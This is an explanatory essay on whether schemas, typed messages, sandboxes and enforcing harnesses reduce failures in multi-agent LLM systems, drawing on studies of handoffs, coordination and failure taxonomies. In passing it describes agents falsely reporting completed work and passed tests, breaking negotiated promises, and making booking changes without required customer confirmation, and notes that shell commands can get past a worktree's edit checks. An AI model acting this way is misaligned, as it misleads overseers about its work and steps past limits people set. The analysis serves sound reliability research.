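# Whether Structured Interfaces and Sandboxing Remove Reliability Failures in LLM Agent Systems

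## What sandboxes, schemas and typed messages are

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop and carries out the operations it requests, such as reading a file or searching the web. The program returns each result to the model as input for the next step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

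In a *multi-agent system*, two or more agents work on one task and can pass messages or share work. Developers often try to make these systems reliable by giving the agents closed-off environments to work in and fixed formats for what they send each other. Developers disagree about how much this achieves, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use the same words for different things.

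### The software around the model

In an LLM agent, the model requests actions and a program runs them. Pirch and colleagues describe this process as a loop. The program assembles a list of messages, starting with standing instructions and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. The model returns a structured response that names a tool and its arguments, a request known as a *tool call*. A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file or sends an email. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the list and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the loop reaches a limit on steps.

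The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, passes the messages and enforces limits. Usage of the term is still settling. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also includes the agent's stored memory and reusable instructions, and presents its account as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing reliability because it refers to the software that enforces limits. The harness can cap the number of steps, the cost of each step, the running time, and how deep a chain of agents launching other agents may go. It can also refuse every call to the delete tool, whatever the model has read. A line in the prompt such as "never delete files" can't enforce this, because it is only more text for the model to read, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override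 it.

A *sandbox* is an execution environment that limits what an agent's actions can read, change or reach. Zhou and colleagues describe coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with its own snapshot of the file system, restricted network access and a quota of computing resources. Developers commonly build sandboxes from *containers*, which are isolated process environments packaged with their own file systems. The protection a container provides depends on what its owner connects to it. For example, an agent in a container that holds the password to a live database can still change that database.

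A *worktree* is a separate working copy of a repository in git, the version-control system for code. Each worktree has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history, so two agents in separate worktrees can edit the same file without overwriting each other's changes. A worktree isolates an agent much less than a sandbox does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the main copy of the code. According to Anthropic's documentation, these checks do not track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command can get past them unless the permission or sandbox settings stop it.

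### Schemas, typed messages and two protocols

Agents and tools mostly exchange data as JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. A *schema* describes the fields, types and allowed values of a message in a form that software can check. A *typed message* is one that must match a schema before the receiving software accepts it.

A schema is data and contains no program code, which limits what it can express. *What is a schema?*, an introduction to the widely used schema language JSON Schema, states that the language cannot express some constraints on the relationships between data elements. A complex format will therefore probably need both a structural check against the schema and a semantic check written in a general-purpose programming language.

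The harness usually checks a message after the model has written it, and sends back an error if the check fails. Some systems instead use constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens (fragments of text) that keep the output valid under the schema.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a public standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. It specifies how an agent discovers which tools a server offers and how it calls one. Each tool has a schema for its input and can also have one for its output.

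Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results, even when different companies built them (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reduces the standard to four objects: a card that describes what an agent can do, a task with an identifier and a state, the messages about the task, and the artifacts the task produces.

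Neither standard guarantees anything unless a particular piece of software checks for compliance. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification says that servers *must* validate all tool inputs and *must* return results that fit any output schema they declare, but it says only that clients *should* check those results. A schema is also only as strict as its author made it. For a tool that takes no arguments, the specification permits either a schema that accepts only an empty object or one that accepts an object with any fields.

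### One job, from planner to reviewer

Suppose an online shop wants free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. Three agents handle the job. A planner breaks the request into tasks, a coder changes the code, and a reviewer decides whether the change goes in. The planner starts by sending the coder a typed task:

```json
{
  "task_id": "ship-12",
  "file": "shipping.py",
  "rule": "free_shipping",
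  "minimum_order": 50,
  "test": "test_shipping.py"
}
```

The schema for this message requires all five fields and forbids any others. It allows only a few named rules, and `minimum_order` must be a positive whole number. If the planner leaves that field out or writes "fifty euros" in it, the message has a *format error*, meaning that it does not parse or does not match its schema. The harness can reject the message before it reaches the coder, then ask the planner to try again.

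Now suppose the planner writes 500, which is the wrong number. This is a *value error*, a message that fits its schema but whose content is false or unsuitable. A developer could add a rule that rejects any threshold above 200, which would catch 500 but not 60. The correct number is in the shop owner's request, which is written in ordinary language and is not available to the schema.

Some value errors are easier to catch. The Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to the standard, uses the example of a flight-booking tool. The tool's schema can require a departure date to be formatted as a date but cannot require it to be in the future, which a line of ordinary code on the server can check. If the resulting error went only to the surrounding program, the model never received the reason its call had failed. The code editor Cursor would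 send a date in 2024 when the user had given only a day and a month, and then repeat the same call three times. The standard now treats such errors as results that should be passed to the model, so that it can correct the date and retry.

In the shop example, the coder starts work in a container that holds its own worktree. The harness can validate the arguments of each tool call, refuse edits to files outside the worktree, block network access and stop the agent when its time runs out. If the coder runs a command that wipes the disk, only the container's disk is wiped. But none of these checks would catch code that gives free shipping to orders under 50 euros instead of over, because the coder is allowed to edit that file.

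While the coder works, the shop owner mentions that overseas orders do not qualify. The planner may never pass this on, or the coder may receive it and keep using the old rule. Either way, the failure is a *message ignored or never sent*. Software can help with delivery. In Claude Code's experimental feature for teams of agents, each agent's mailbox is a file. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the program validates every entry when it reads the file and removes the malformed ones. It reports a message as sent once the write to the recipient's file succeeds, which doesn't show that the recipient will change course. A message that no agent wrote is harder still to deal with, since there is nothing to validate. A harness could require the coder to acknowledge each update, but the coder could send a valid acknowledgement and change nothing.

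Meanwhile, a second coder working in another worktree switches the shop's order totals from euros to cents. It updates every place in its copy that uses a total, but its copy doesn't contain the free-shipping rule. Both coders' tests pass. They edited different files, so git merges the changes without reporting a conflict, and the shop now offers free shipping on any order of 50 cents or more. This is *incompatible work*, meaning changes that work separately but fail when combined. A test of the merged code would catch the error if someone had written one that runs a realistic total through the new rule.

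The first coder then reports a status of "completed" and a field that reads `"tests_passed": true`, although it never ran the tests. This is a *false completion*, a claim that work is done when it is not. It is also a value error, since the report fits its schema but is untrue. It has a separate name because it leads the other agents to stop working on the task and build on a result that does not exist.

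The harness can check the coder's claim by running `test_shipping.py` itself and refusing the status if the test fails. Claude Code lets developers attach a script that runs whenever an agent marks a task complete and can block the status change. This check is only as reliable as the test it runs. Checking is harder between companies because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. Ghumare explains that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The protocol defines named errors for illegal moves, such as cancelling a task that has already finished, but the caller has to check whether a "completed" task contains any finished work.

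The reviewer comes last and returns either "accept" or "reject". Software can require one of those two words, check that the verdict came from the reviewer and not from the coder, and refuse to merge anything without it. It cannot check whether the reviewer looked at the change. Approval can even happen without any review. When an agent on a Claude Code team submits a plan for approval, the program approves it in the lead agent's session as soon as the request arrives, although the agent's later edits and commands still go through permission prompts. A log would show a request followed by an approval, both in the correct format.

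### Three meanings of "remove"

A developer who says that a measure removes a failure can mean at least three things, and the shop has an example of each.

The measure may make the failure impossible by construction. If every task goes through the schema check, no task with "fifty euros" in the `minimum_order` field reaches the coder. This guarantee is strong but narrow. It covers only what the coder receives, and it fails if a task can reach the coder by a route that skips the check. It also doesn't ensure that the planner ever produces a valid task. If the planner keeps failing the check, free shipping doesn't get implemented, though that is better than a corrupted result.

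The measure may instead make the failure rarer. For example, a reviewer that reads the code will catch some wrong thresholds and miss others. Nobody can work out how many from the design, so a claim that the measure reduces failures needs measurement.

The remaining possibility is that the failure happens as often as before but does less damage. A container lets the coder run a destructive command but ensures that the command destroys only a disposable copy. Rollback also limits the damage, by restoring an earlier saved state.

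A single measure can affect different failures differently. The typed task prevents format errors from reaching the coder. It may also make value errors somewhat rarer, since a required field forces the planner to give a number for the threshold, which a loosely worded request might have left out. It does not affect whether the coder later misreports the test results.

Much of the dispute over structure comes from confusing these meanings. Davis, a content strategist at the code-hosting company GitHub, argues that most failures of multi-agent workflows come from missing structure. With MCP in place, Davis writes, agents "can't invent fields" or omit required inputs. This is a claim that the system's construction prevents format errors, and it is correct where the software enforces a strict schema. In the same article, Davis also promises patterns that make agent systems "more reliable", which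 is a claim about how often whole jobs fail. The first claim supports the second very little unless format errors make up a large share of failures. If one failure in twenty were a format error, a perfect schema check would prevent only 5% of failures.

A valid message with a false value in it proves that schemas do not guarantee correctness, but sceptics can wrongly take it as proof that schemas do not reduce errors. The example does not show whether a system with schemas goes wrong less often than one without them, which is usually what a developer deciding whether to add them wants to know.

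## The case that missing structure causes most failures

Distributed systems, in which programs run on separate machines and exchange messages, can fail even when each program works correctly alone. One program acts on old information, or two programs each rely on the other to do a check, so neither does it. Davis argues that teams of agents fail for the same reasons, and reports that at GitHub they have behaved much more like distributed systems than like chat interfaces. For example, one agent closes an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) that another has just opened, or ships a change that fails a later check it had no information about. The agents in these examples have not necessarily reasoned badly, and a more capable model in the same position would lack the same information. This is the best reason to blame the missing structure rather than the model.

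Davis's remedy starts with typed schemas for the data that agents exchange. Schemas stop invalid messages before another agent can act on them. They also make debugging easier, because engineers can see which message broke which schema instead of guessing from logs.

Typed data still leaves an agent free to choose the wrong kind of action. Davis's example is the instruction "Analyze this issue and help the team take action". One agent might close the issue, while others assign it, escalate it or do nothing. Each response is a reasonable reading of the instruction, but no other program can rely on getting a particular one. An *action schema* lists the allowed actions and what each must contain, and the agent has to return exactly one of them:

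| Action | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| `request-more-info` | a list of what is missing |
| `assign` | the name of the person to assign |
| `close-as-duplicate` | the number of the issue it duplicates |
| `no-action` | nothing further |

Suppose a user reports that an app crashes at login. The schema prevents the agent from replying with a paragraph of advice, or from assigning and closing the issue at the same time. The agent can close the issue only by naming another issue that this one duplicates. If the agent names issue 212, ordinary code can check that issue 212 exists. But the schema accepts any number, so it doesn't establish that issue 212 describes the same crash.

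An action schema therefore prevents format errors and also enforces the developer's decision that agents may not close issues for vague reasons, rather than leaving that decision to the model. But the schema doesn't stop an agent from shipping a change when it has no information about a later check, so the harness has to run that check.

For enforcement, the last part of the remedy, Davis relies on the Model Context Protocol, which helps only where servers actually do the validation.

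Davis draws on GitHub's experience with its Copilot products and internal automations but reports no measurements. The article doesn't count failures or compare workflows with and without schemas, so it doesn't support the claim that missing structure causes most failures. Davis also concedes that workflows still fail with typed data, because models follow explicit instructions and not implied intent. This broadens "structure" to include clear instructions as well as schemas. If structure means anything a developer could have spelled out, almost every failure looks like missing structure in hindsight. The claim is testable only if structure means something narrower, such as a fixed format for what one agent passes to another.

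### Structured handoffs

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute make this narrower claim in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They focus on the *handoff*, the point where one agent passes work to another. They argue that if agents hand work over in free text, communication can fail in essentially unlimited ways. They call this problem "significantly addressable" by requiring a schema for every handoff.

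Their example is an insurer with one agent that sorts incoming claims and another that assesses them. The first agent could write "this claim is for this amount under this policy", but with a structured handoff it sends a claim number, a policy number, the date of the incident, the amount and a list of supporting documents. The second agent doesn't have to work out which number is which, and software can reject a claim that arrives without a date.

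In a second example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. If the request is in prose, the missing details are easy to overlook, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport, the one in the head office's city. With a structured request, a program can detect that the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks for the missing details.

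This works only if someone knew in advance that the departure airport mattered. It also depends on the chatbot leaving the field empty. If the chatbot guesses the head office's airport, the request passes the check and the contractor still gets the wrong flight.

Reid and colleagues don't test the recommendation. They support it partly by citing Davis's article, so the two sources are not independent. They also cite the Berkeley failure taxonomy for the estimate that about a third of failures involve miscoordination between agents. They don't present schemas as sufficient, and also recommend explicit roles, requests for clarification and logs of what each agent inferred. They note that agents can lose track of a task when the context grows long.

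*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested structured handoffs by having six models take over unfinished work from another agent. Each model received either the end of the earlier transcript or a structured record of the same length, covering facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. In 300 tasks that required finding the code relevant to a software issue, the structured record raised all six models' scores. GPT-5.4's rose from 0.075 to 0.229 out of 1. In another 739 tasks, which tested whether the model respected earlier decisions and already finished operations, the record raised average scores for five models but lowered Kimi K2's from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100.

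These gains come at least partly from the structured record's wider coverage. It drew on the whole history, while the recent transcript contained only the end. In 217 of the 300 code tasks, at least one relevant file appeared in the full history and none appeared in the recent transcript. In the 739 continuation tasks, all six models did better with the full history than with the structured record.

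*Handoff Debt* (2026) similarly found that structured notes had no consistent advantage over prose summaries when coding agents took over interrupted tasks. When Qwen handed over to Gemma after its first edit, the success rate was 40.0% with structured notes and 48.0% with a summary. When Qwen handed over to Devstral after its first test result, structured notes did better, at 50.7% against 45.3%. In both cases, the raw record of the earlier work did at least as well as either, but it made the prompt much longer. Structure seems to be a good way to shorten the record when an agent can't be given all of it, which is a smaller benefit than its proponents claim.

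The best result for structured handoffs concerns a single kind of information. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a reviewer had correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. The reviewer's finding was then handed off to an executor that couldn't see the underlying policy. The handoff often mentioned the approval but described it as a formality. Given a set of these damaged handoffs, the executor chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The researchers then added four fields to the same handoffs: a label to stop work, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what the executor could do instead. Forbidden actions fell to zero. When the researchers left out only the stop label, the rate was 7.0%.

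The damaged handoffs, however, were already structured, with status fields and a recommended action. They lacked an accurate statement of the constraint. Compression that kept the schema still weakened the constraint in 27.8% of cases, although no forbidden action followed. A simpler remedy, a prompt telling the executor to check for authorisation, cut forbidden actions to 1.6% without repairing the handoffs.

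### Workflows that cannot deadlock

Some coordination failures involve no faulty message. In a *deadlock*, agents wait for messages that will never come, because each agent's next step depends on another's. Checking messages one at a time can't prevent this, so the structure has to cover the whole exchange.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) offers a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. A message sequence chart is a standard notation for communication protocols. Each participant has a vertical line, called a lifeline, which shows its actions in order, and arrows between lifelines show messages. Bollig and colleagues turn this notation into a small programming language. The developer writes one *global workflow* covering all the agents, and software derives a separate local program for each agent, a step called *projection*.

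Suppose a writer drafts an article and a reviewer either comments on it or approves it. After approval, the writer publishes the article and sends the reviewer a link. A developer who writes the two programs separately might produce this:

- The writer sends a draft and waits for comments.
- The reviewer reads the draft. If it has comments, it sends them. If it has none, it waits for the link.

When the reviewer approves a draft, it has no comments to send, so it waits for the link. The writer receives no notice of the approval and keeps waiting for comments. Both agents wait forever, although every message they sent was valid. One test would expose this mistake in a system of two agents, but with ten agents and several branches, the deadlock might need a rare combination of decisions that testing could easily miss.

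In a simplified form of the notation, the global workflow looks like this:

```text
Writer:              draft = write(task)
Writer -> Reviewer:  draft
Reviewer:            approved, comments = review(draft)

while not approved (Reviewer decides):
    Reviewer -> Writer:  comments
    Writer:              draft = revise(draft, comments)
    Writer -> Reviewer:  draft
    Reviewer:            approved, comments = review(draft)

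afterwards:
    Writer:              link = publish(draft)
    Writer -> Reviewer:  link
```

Projection turns each arrow into a send in one program and a matching receive in the other. An action such as `review` goes only into the program of the agent that performs it. Every loop and branch has a named owner, here the reviewer, and projection adds messages that announce the owner's decisions to the other agents involved. The resulting programs are:

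```text
Writer                              Reviewer
write and send draft                receive and review draft
wait for the decision               while not approved:
  if "again":                         send "again"
    receive comments                  send comments
    revise and send draft             receive and review draft
    wait for the next decision      send "done"
  if "done":                        receive link
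    publish and send link
```

The developer never wrote the "again" and "done" messages. When the reviewer approves a draft, its program sends "done", and the writer publishes instead of waiting for comments. The faulty version can't occur because the language has no way to express a receive without a matching send, or a branch that one agent takes without telling the others it affects.

Bollig and colleagues proved that projection makes every well-typed workflow deadlock-free, and they checked the proof in Lean. A system is deadlock-free if every partial execution, in which each agent has completed some part of its own program, can continue to a complete one, in which all agents finish and every message arrives. Projection also preserves order. For example, if a workflow puts a payment after a person's approval, the local programs keep it there.

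The proof treats each model call as a closed box with typed inputs and outputs. In the example, `review` must return true or false along with some text. If the draft contains an invented quotation and the reviewer returns true, the "done" message arrives as it should and the writer publishes the quotation. The proof also assumes that loops end. A reviewer that never approves anything keeps both agents running indefinitely without a deadlock, unless the developer caps the number of rounds.

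Bollig and colleagues found the same gap between structure and correctness when they asked models to write workflows that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. In half the runs the problem included a division by zero, in which case the workflow was supposed to return 0 for the whole problem. Software checked each workflow and returned any errors to the model, which had up to eight attempts. GPT-4.1 passed the check on its first attempt in all ten runs, and all ten workflows ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini never passed on its first attempt, but it passed within eight attempts in every run and was right nine times. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that a workflow can pass every structural check and still give the wrong answer.

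### Messages that point to shared data

Researchers were asking what a message type guarantees long before language models existed. KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, a later standard, label each message with a type such as "inform" or "request". Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026) recount in *G2CP* that FIPA-ACL defined these types by the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that meaning should rest on public commitments instead, because outsiders can observe commitments but not private mental states. In his view, an agent that agrees to a request commits itself to the requester, and a record of later events can show whether it kept that commitment. Neither approach settled what the words inside a message referred to. Agents often had different vocabularies, and developers struggled to translate between them.

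Ben Khaled and Monticolo have agents send each other operations on a shared *knowledge graph*, a database of things and the relationships between them, instead of prose. In their example, one maintenance agent diagnoses a bearing failure and asks another for "the repair procedure". The second agent finds a procedure for a different type of bearing, and a third prices the wrong parts. Under their protocol, G2CP, the first agent instead sends an instruction to start at the entry for part B-4521 and follow links of the type "addressed by" for one step. The message identifies the part exactly, and anyone can repeat the operation to check the result.

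They compared four systems on 500 synthetic questions about a hydraulic press. All four used the same graph and the same language models:

| System | Correct answers | Tokens exchanged per question | Claims without support in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents, free text | 67% | 2,847 | 23% |
| Several agents, JSON | 74% | 2,134 | 18% |
| Single agent | 71% | 1,456 | 14% |
| Several agents, G2CP | 90% | 768 | 2% |

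They also tested 21 real maintenance cases from two companies. G2CP gave the correct diagnosis in 18 cases and the free-text system in 11.

This is some of the best evidence for the position, but most of the improvement came from graph operations, which are more specific than a fixed message format. Switching from free text to JSON added seven percentage points, which put the JSON system only three points above a single agent, which has no other agent to misunderstand. Switching from JSON to graph operations added another 16 points.

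Part of G2CP's gain may come from better database searches rather than better communication. In the free-text and JSON systems, agents wrote their own database queries, while G2CP restricted them to a narrow set of operations. When the researchers removed G2CP's limit on how many links to follow, accuracy fell to 74%, the same as with JSON, because agents retrieved too much irrelevant material.

G2CP also needs a suitable graph, which takes 200 to 500 hours to build if none exists. One of its three failures on the real cases involved a custom-modified component missing from the graph. The experiments used GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, both old models by 2026, so they don't show how much newer agents would gain.

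### Promises that a program enforces

An agent can also communicate clearly and then fail to do what it promised. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested whether enforceable contracts help. In its game, CT-Bench, two agents cross a board of coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left.

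In the main version of the game, agents promise to pay for each other's future moves, and nothing forces them to keep these promises. Agents failed to keep an average of 32% of their promises across six models. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Before the game starts, agents can also negotiate a contract. Under a *programmatic* contract, they talk freely, and a separate model then summarises their agreement as JSON, listing which agent will supply the chips for which squares. Once both agents accept the summary, a program transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that can't supply the chips it owes scores zero. Under a *natural-language* contract, a judge model rereads the negotiation at every turn, without a JSON summary, and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

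The researchers ran the game on 80 boards. With programmatic contracts, the two agents' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The difference between the kinds of contract was clearest on boards where neither agent could reach the goal alone. On those boards, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmatic contract and 46% with a natural-language one.

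Natural-language and programmatic contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game. The two agents together needed help with four, so they had to make further deals under either kind. Under natural-language contracts, they proposed about half as many deals as under programmatic ones, and when they turned one down, they usually said that the contract already covered their needs, which was often untrue. Enforcement ensured that agents kept the promises in programmatic contracts, but they still had to work out which promises they needed.

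The game is far simpler than most work that developers give agents. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and five of the six played each board once per contract type. The models' scores also differed greatly without contracts. Llama Maverick already reached 97% of the maximum, so contracts could improve its score only slightly.

In CT-Bench, the agents negotiated in ordinary language and only the final agreement had a fixed form. *GenCoord* (2026) suggests that structuring only the agreement can be enough. One group of agents negotiated in a strict message language and succeeded in all 768 trials. Another group talked freely, then submitted a structured commitment, and succeeded in 766. In one of the two failures, the agents did exactly what they had committed to, but that work didn't fit the task.

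### Whether coordination theory applies to language models

The formal version of this position borrows from theories about ordinary programs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that language models break three assumptions those theories usually make. The same input can produce different outputs. Messages are natural-language strings with no formal type, so a receiver can expect them only to come close to the right schema, and only most of the time. Meaning can also drift as agents restate each other's messages, even when no single step contains an obvious error. They still want developers to specify coordination explicitly, but they object to applying the older theories unchanged.

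The proof of deadlock freedom for message sequence charts assumes only that each model call eventually returns a value of the right type. The guarantee holds whichever value that is, so a model can give different outputs for the same input without causing a deadlock.

Checking messages when they arrive addresses the second point, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov themselves propose validating each output and asking the model to redo any output that fails. As with the shop's typed task, this guarantees only the form of the message.

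Software can similarly enforce the order of actions. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) notes that a language model cannot be type-checked like a program, and so enforces the rules while the model runs. The harness offers the model only the tools allowed at each step. *XFlow* (2026) applies a related idea to multi-agent workflows, turning a written protocol into software that controls tool access and records state changes.

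Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. The simulated customers told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent, which had the rule only in its prompt, made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 runs with GPT-4.1 and 29 of 128 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent had no access to the tools that change bookings until the customer said yes, and it made no unconfirmed changes. With GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent completed 22 tasks and the standard agent completed 20. With Haiku, they completed 105 and 112. Neither difference in completions was statistically significant.

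The harness was certain to produce zero violations, because the test for a violation and the rule for unlocking the tools used the same definition of "yes". The standard agent's failures are more informative, because they show that a capable model can break a clear written rule under mild pressure and that the harness can prevent this with little apparent downside. The standard agent never broke the rule with cooperative customers, however. The experiment also involved one agent and a customer, not a team of agents. The definition of "yes" was crude, since a customer who answered "yes, but not that one" would have unlocked the tools.

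The answer to the third point, about drifting meaning, is the weakest. G2CP prevents drift in references to parts and faults, but only those in its graph. When agents have to summarise judgements in words, a schema can preserve a field while the meaning of its contents changes. This happened to more than a quarter of the constraints in Sun and colleagues' schema-preserving handoffs.

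## The case that structure leaves the main failures in place

The opposing position is that teams of agents fail mostly for reasons other than malformed messages. The main evidence for it comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies failures found in logs of multi-agent systems. The most common were agents repeating finished steps, acting against their own reasoning and not recognising when to stop. An agent can make all of these mistakes even if every message it sends is correctly formatted.

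### How the study counted failures

The study comes mainly from the University of California, Berkeley. Human experts read 150 *traces*, which are complete logs of what each agent wrote and did during a run. They started without a fixed list of categories and built the categories from what they found. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 *failure modes* in three groups.

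Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, to see whether the definitions were clear enough to apply consistently. Their agreement reached 0.88 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters because most traces lack any given failure, so two people who always answered "absent" would usually agree. If chance agreement were 80%, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the annotators agreed on 97.6% of labels. However, the agreement study was small, with 19 traces in four rounds. The researchers revised the taxonomy between rounds, so only the last round tested the final 14 modes.

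A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77 on the same scale. *MAESTRO* (2026), a separate evaluation of multi-agent systems, found that judge models given identical inputs and definitions could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. Those judges saw only the final answer and the correct answer, while the Berkeley model read whole traces, which should make labelling easier. The figures for individual failure modes still deserve less trust than the totals for the three groups.

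The shares changed between revisions of the paper. In the October 2025 revision, 44.2% of the labels fall under system design, which includes repeating steps and failing to stop at the right point. Another 32.3% fall under inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% under verification. These are shares of labels, not of failed runs, and one run can have many labels. For example, one run of a framework called ChatDev has at least nine of the 14. Preventing a mode with a 10% share would therefore not make 10% of failed runs succeed.

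The models that produced these traces date from 2023 to 2025 and include CodeLlama, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. All are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the mix of failures may have changed.

### A login that failed

The trace that best illustrates this position comes from AppWorld, which simulates everyday services such as email, music and phone contacts. Cemri and colleagues built a team of agents for it, with one for each service and a supervisor. Each service agent could read the documentation for its own service. The supervisor had the user's personal details, including passwords, and the service agents had instructions to ask it about anything unclear.

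In the trace, the supervisor needs information from the user's phone contacts, so the phone agent has to log in. The login tool has a "username" field, where this service requires a phone number, but the supervisor supplies an email address. The login fails, and the phone agent doesn't tell the supervisor that the service needs a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask what the username should look like, and it gives up after several more attempts.

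A phone number and an email address are both strings, so a type check accepts the email address in place of the phone number. The two agents together had everything they needed, since the phone agent had access to the requirement and the supervisor had the number.

Cemri and colleagues argue from failures like this one that standardising message formats isn't enough. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standardise formats between providers, but the agents in these traces failed even though they belonged to the same framework and talked in ordinary language. The researchers attribute this to a breakdown in "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others know and want. An agent that doesn't work out what another agent needs to know will leave it out of a message in any format. CooperBench, a later test of paired coding agents, also found agents with wrong expectations about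 each other's plans. On this view, a lasting remedy needs better message content and probably models trained to work with others.

### What the traces can and cannot show about typed messages

The email address got through only because the field accepted any string. A schema can also restrict which characters a string contains, so the tool's developer could have written this:

```json
"username": {
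  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[0-9]+$",
  "description": "The phone number of the account"
}
```

This schema rejects the email address and states the missing requirement in its description, but it would still accept a friend's phone number. The rejection would also go to the phone agent, which would have to pass the requirement on. In the trace, the phone agent didn't do so even after several failed logins.

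A typed handoff would probably have worked better. If every request to the phone agent had to include a `phone_number` field, the supervisor could have filled it in without working out why the phone agent needed it. A schema can therefore make up for an agent's poor model of another agent whenever the developer can predict what information the other agent will need.

Some needs, like the warning about the switch from euros to cents in the shop example, arise only during the work. The theory-of-mind argument is much stronger for these than for the login.

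The Berkeley traces show that agents fail to coordinate even without a mismatch between different companies' formats. But the data isn't enough to determine how much typed handoffs would help, because the agents mostly talked in natural language and the researchers didn't run a matching set of teams with typed messages. Cemri and colleagues list standardised communication protocols among their proposed remedies, arguing that unstructured text leads to ambiguity.

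In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, including the Berkeley study, and concluded that additional scaffolding (software built around the model) doesn't uniformly improve reliability. They note that coordination problems are decades older than language models. In their view, developers have added a new difficulty by describing roles in natural language and leaving protocols implicit instead of verifying them formally. Supporters of typed messages could cite that diagnosis as a reason for more structure.

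One framework in the dataset, the software engineering system HyperAgent, did have a fixed message format. Its planner sends each of the other agents a message with two fields, one for the context and one for the request. HyperAgent's main failures were repeating steps and verifying work incorrectly. This suggests that a fixed format leaves such failures in place, but both fields contain free prose, so the format guarantees very little. It is also unclear how HyperAgent would have done without the format, which may have prevented misunderstandings that would otherwise have been the main failures.

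Despite its name, the category "inter-agent misalignment" includes failures that can happen to an agent working alone. Its largest mode, at 13.2% of all labels, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, and another, at 7.4%, is drifting off the task. The Gradient Institute's report nevertheless treats the category's whole share, about a third, as miscoordination. The modes that most clearly involve a poor model of someone else's needs or knowledge are failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%). The argument from theory of mind may be right about these three, but together they make up less than a tenth of the labels.

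The traces are also a poor guide to the setting Agent2Agent was designed for, where agents belong to different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems in the Berkeley study shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that directs the agents. According to its analysis, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation all require a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. These three failure modes account for 20.7% of the Berkeley labels. Teams that span companies have other failures that MAST lacks, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful capability. Agent2Agent includes a standard for describing what agents can do, which might help with that.

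### MetaGPT and ChatDev

The Berkeley study also contains evidence that structure can prevent many failures. Cemri and colleagues compared two frameworks that imitate software companies. MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification.

The way each framework passes work between roles suggests an explanation for the improvement other than typed messages. ChatDev divides a project into phases and then into smaller jobs. For each job, two agents talk until one of them marks it finished. They have to decide what to discuss, whether they have already covered it and when to stop, and they can get any of these decisions wrong.

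MetaGPT leaves much less to conversation. *MetaGPT*, the paper that introduced the framework, describes writing standard operating procedures into sequences of prompts. MetaGPT's *MultiAgent 101*, a tutorial, shows a small team that works this way:

1. The user's request triggers the coder, which writes a function.
2. The function triggers the tester, which writes tests for it.
3. The tests trigger the reviewer, which writes a critical comment on them.

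Each message has a label recording which role sent it and which action produced it, and the harness uses the label to decide who acts next. The content is plain text. The coder's prompt asks only for code, and a short program extracts the code from the reply. No schema describes what the code should do or what the reviewer's comment should contain.

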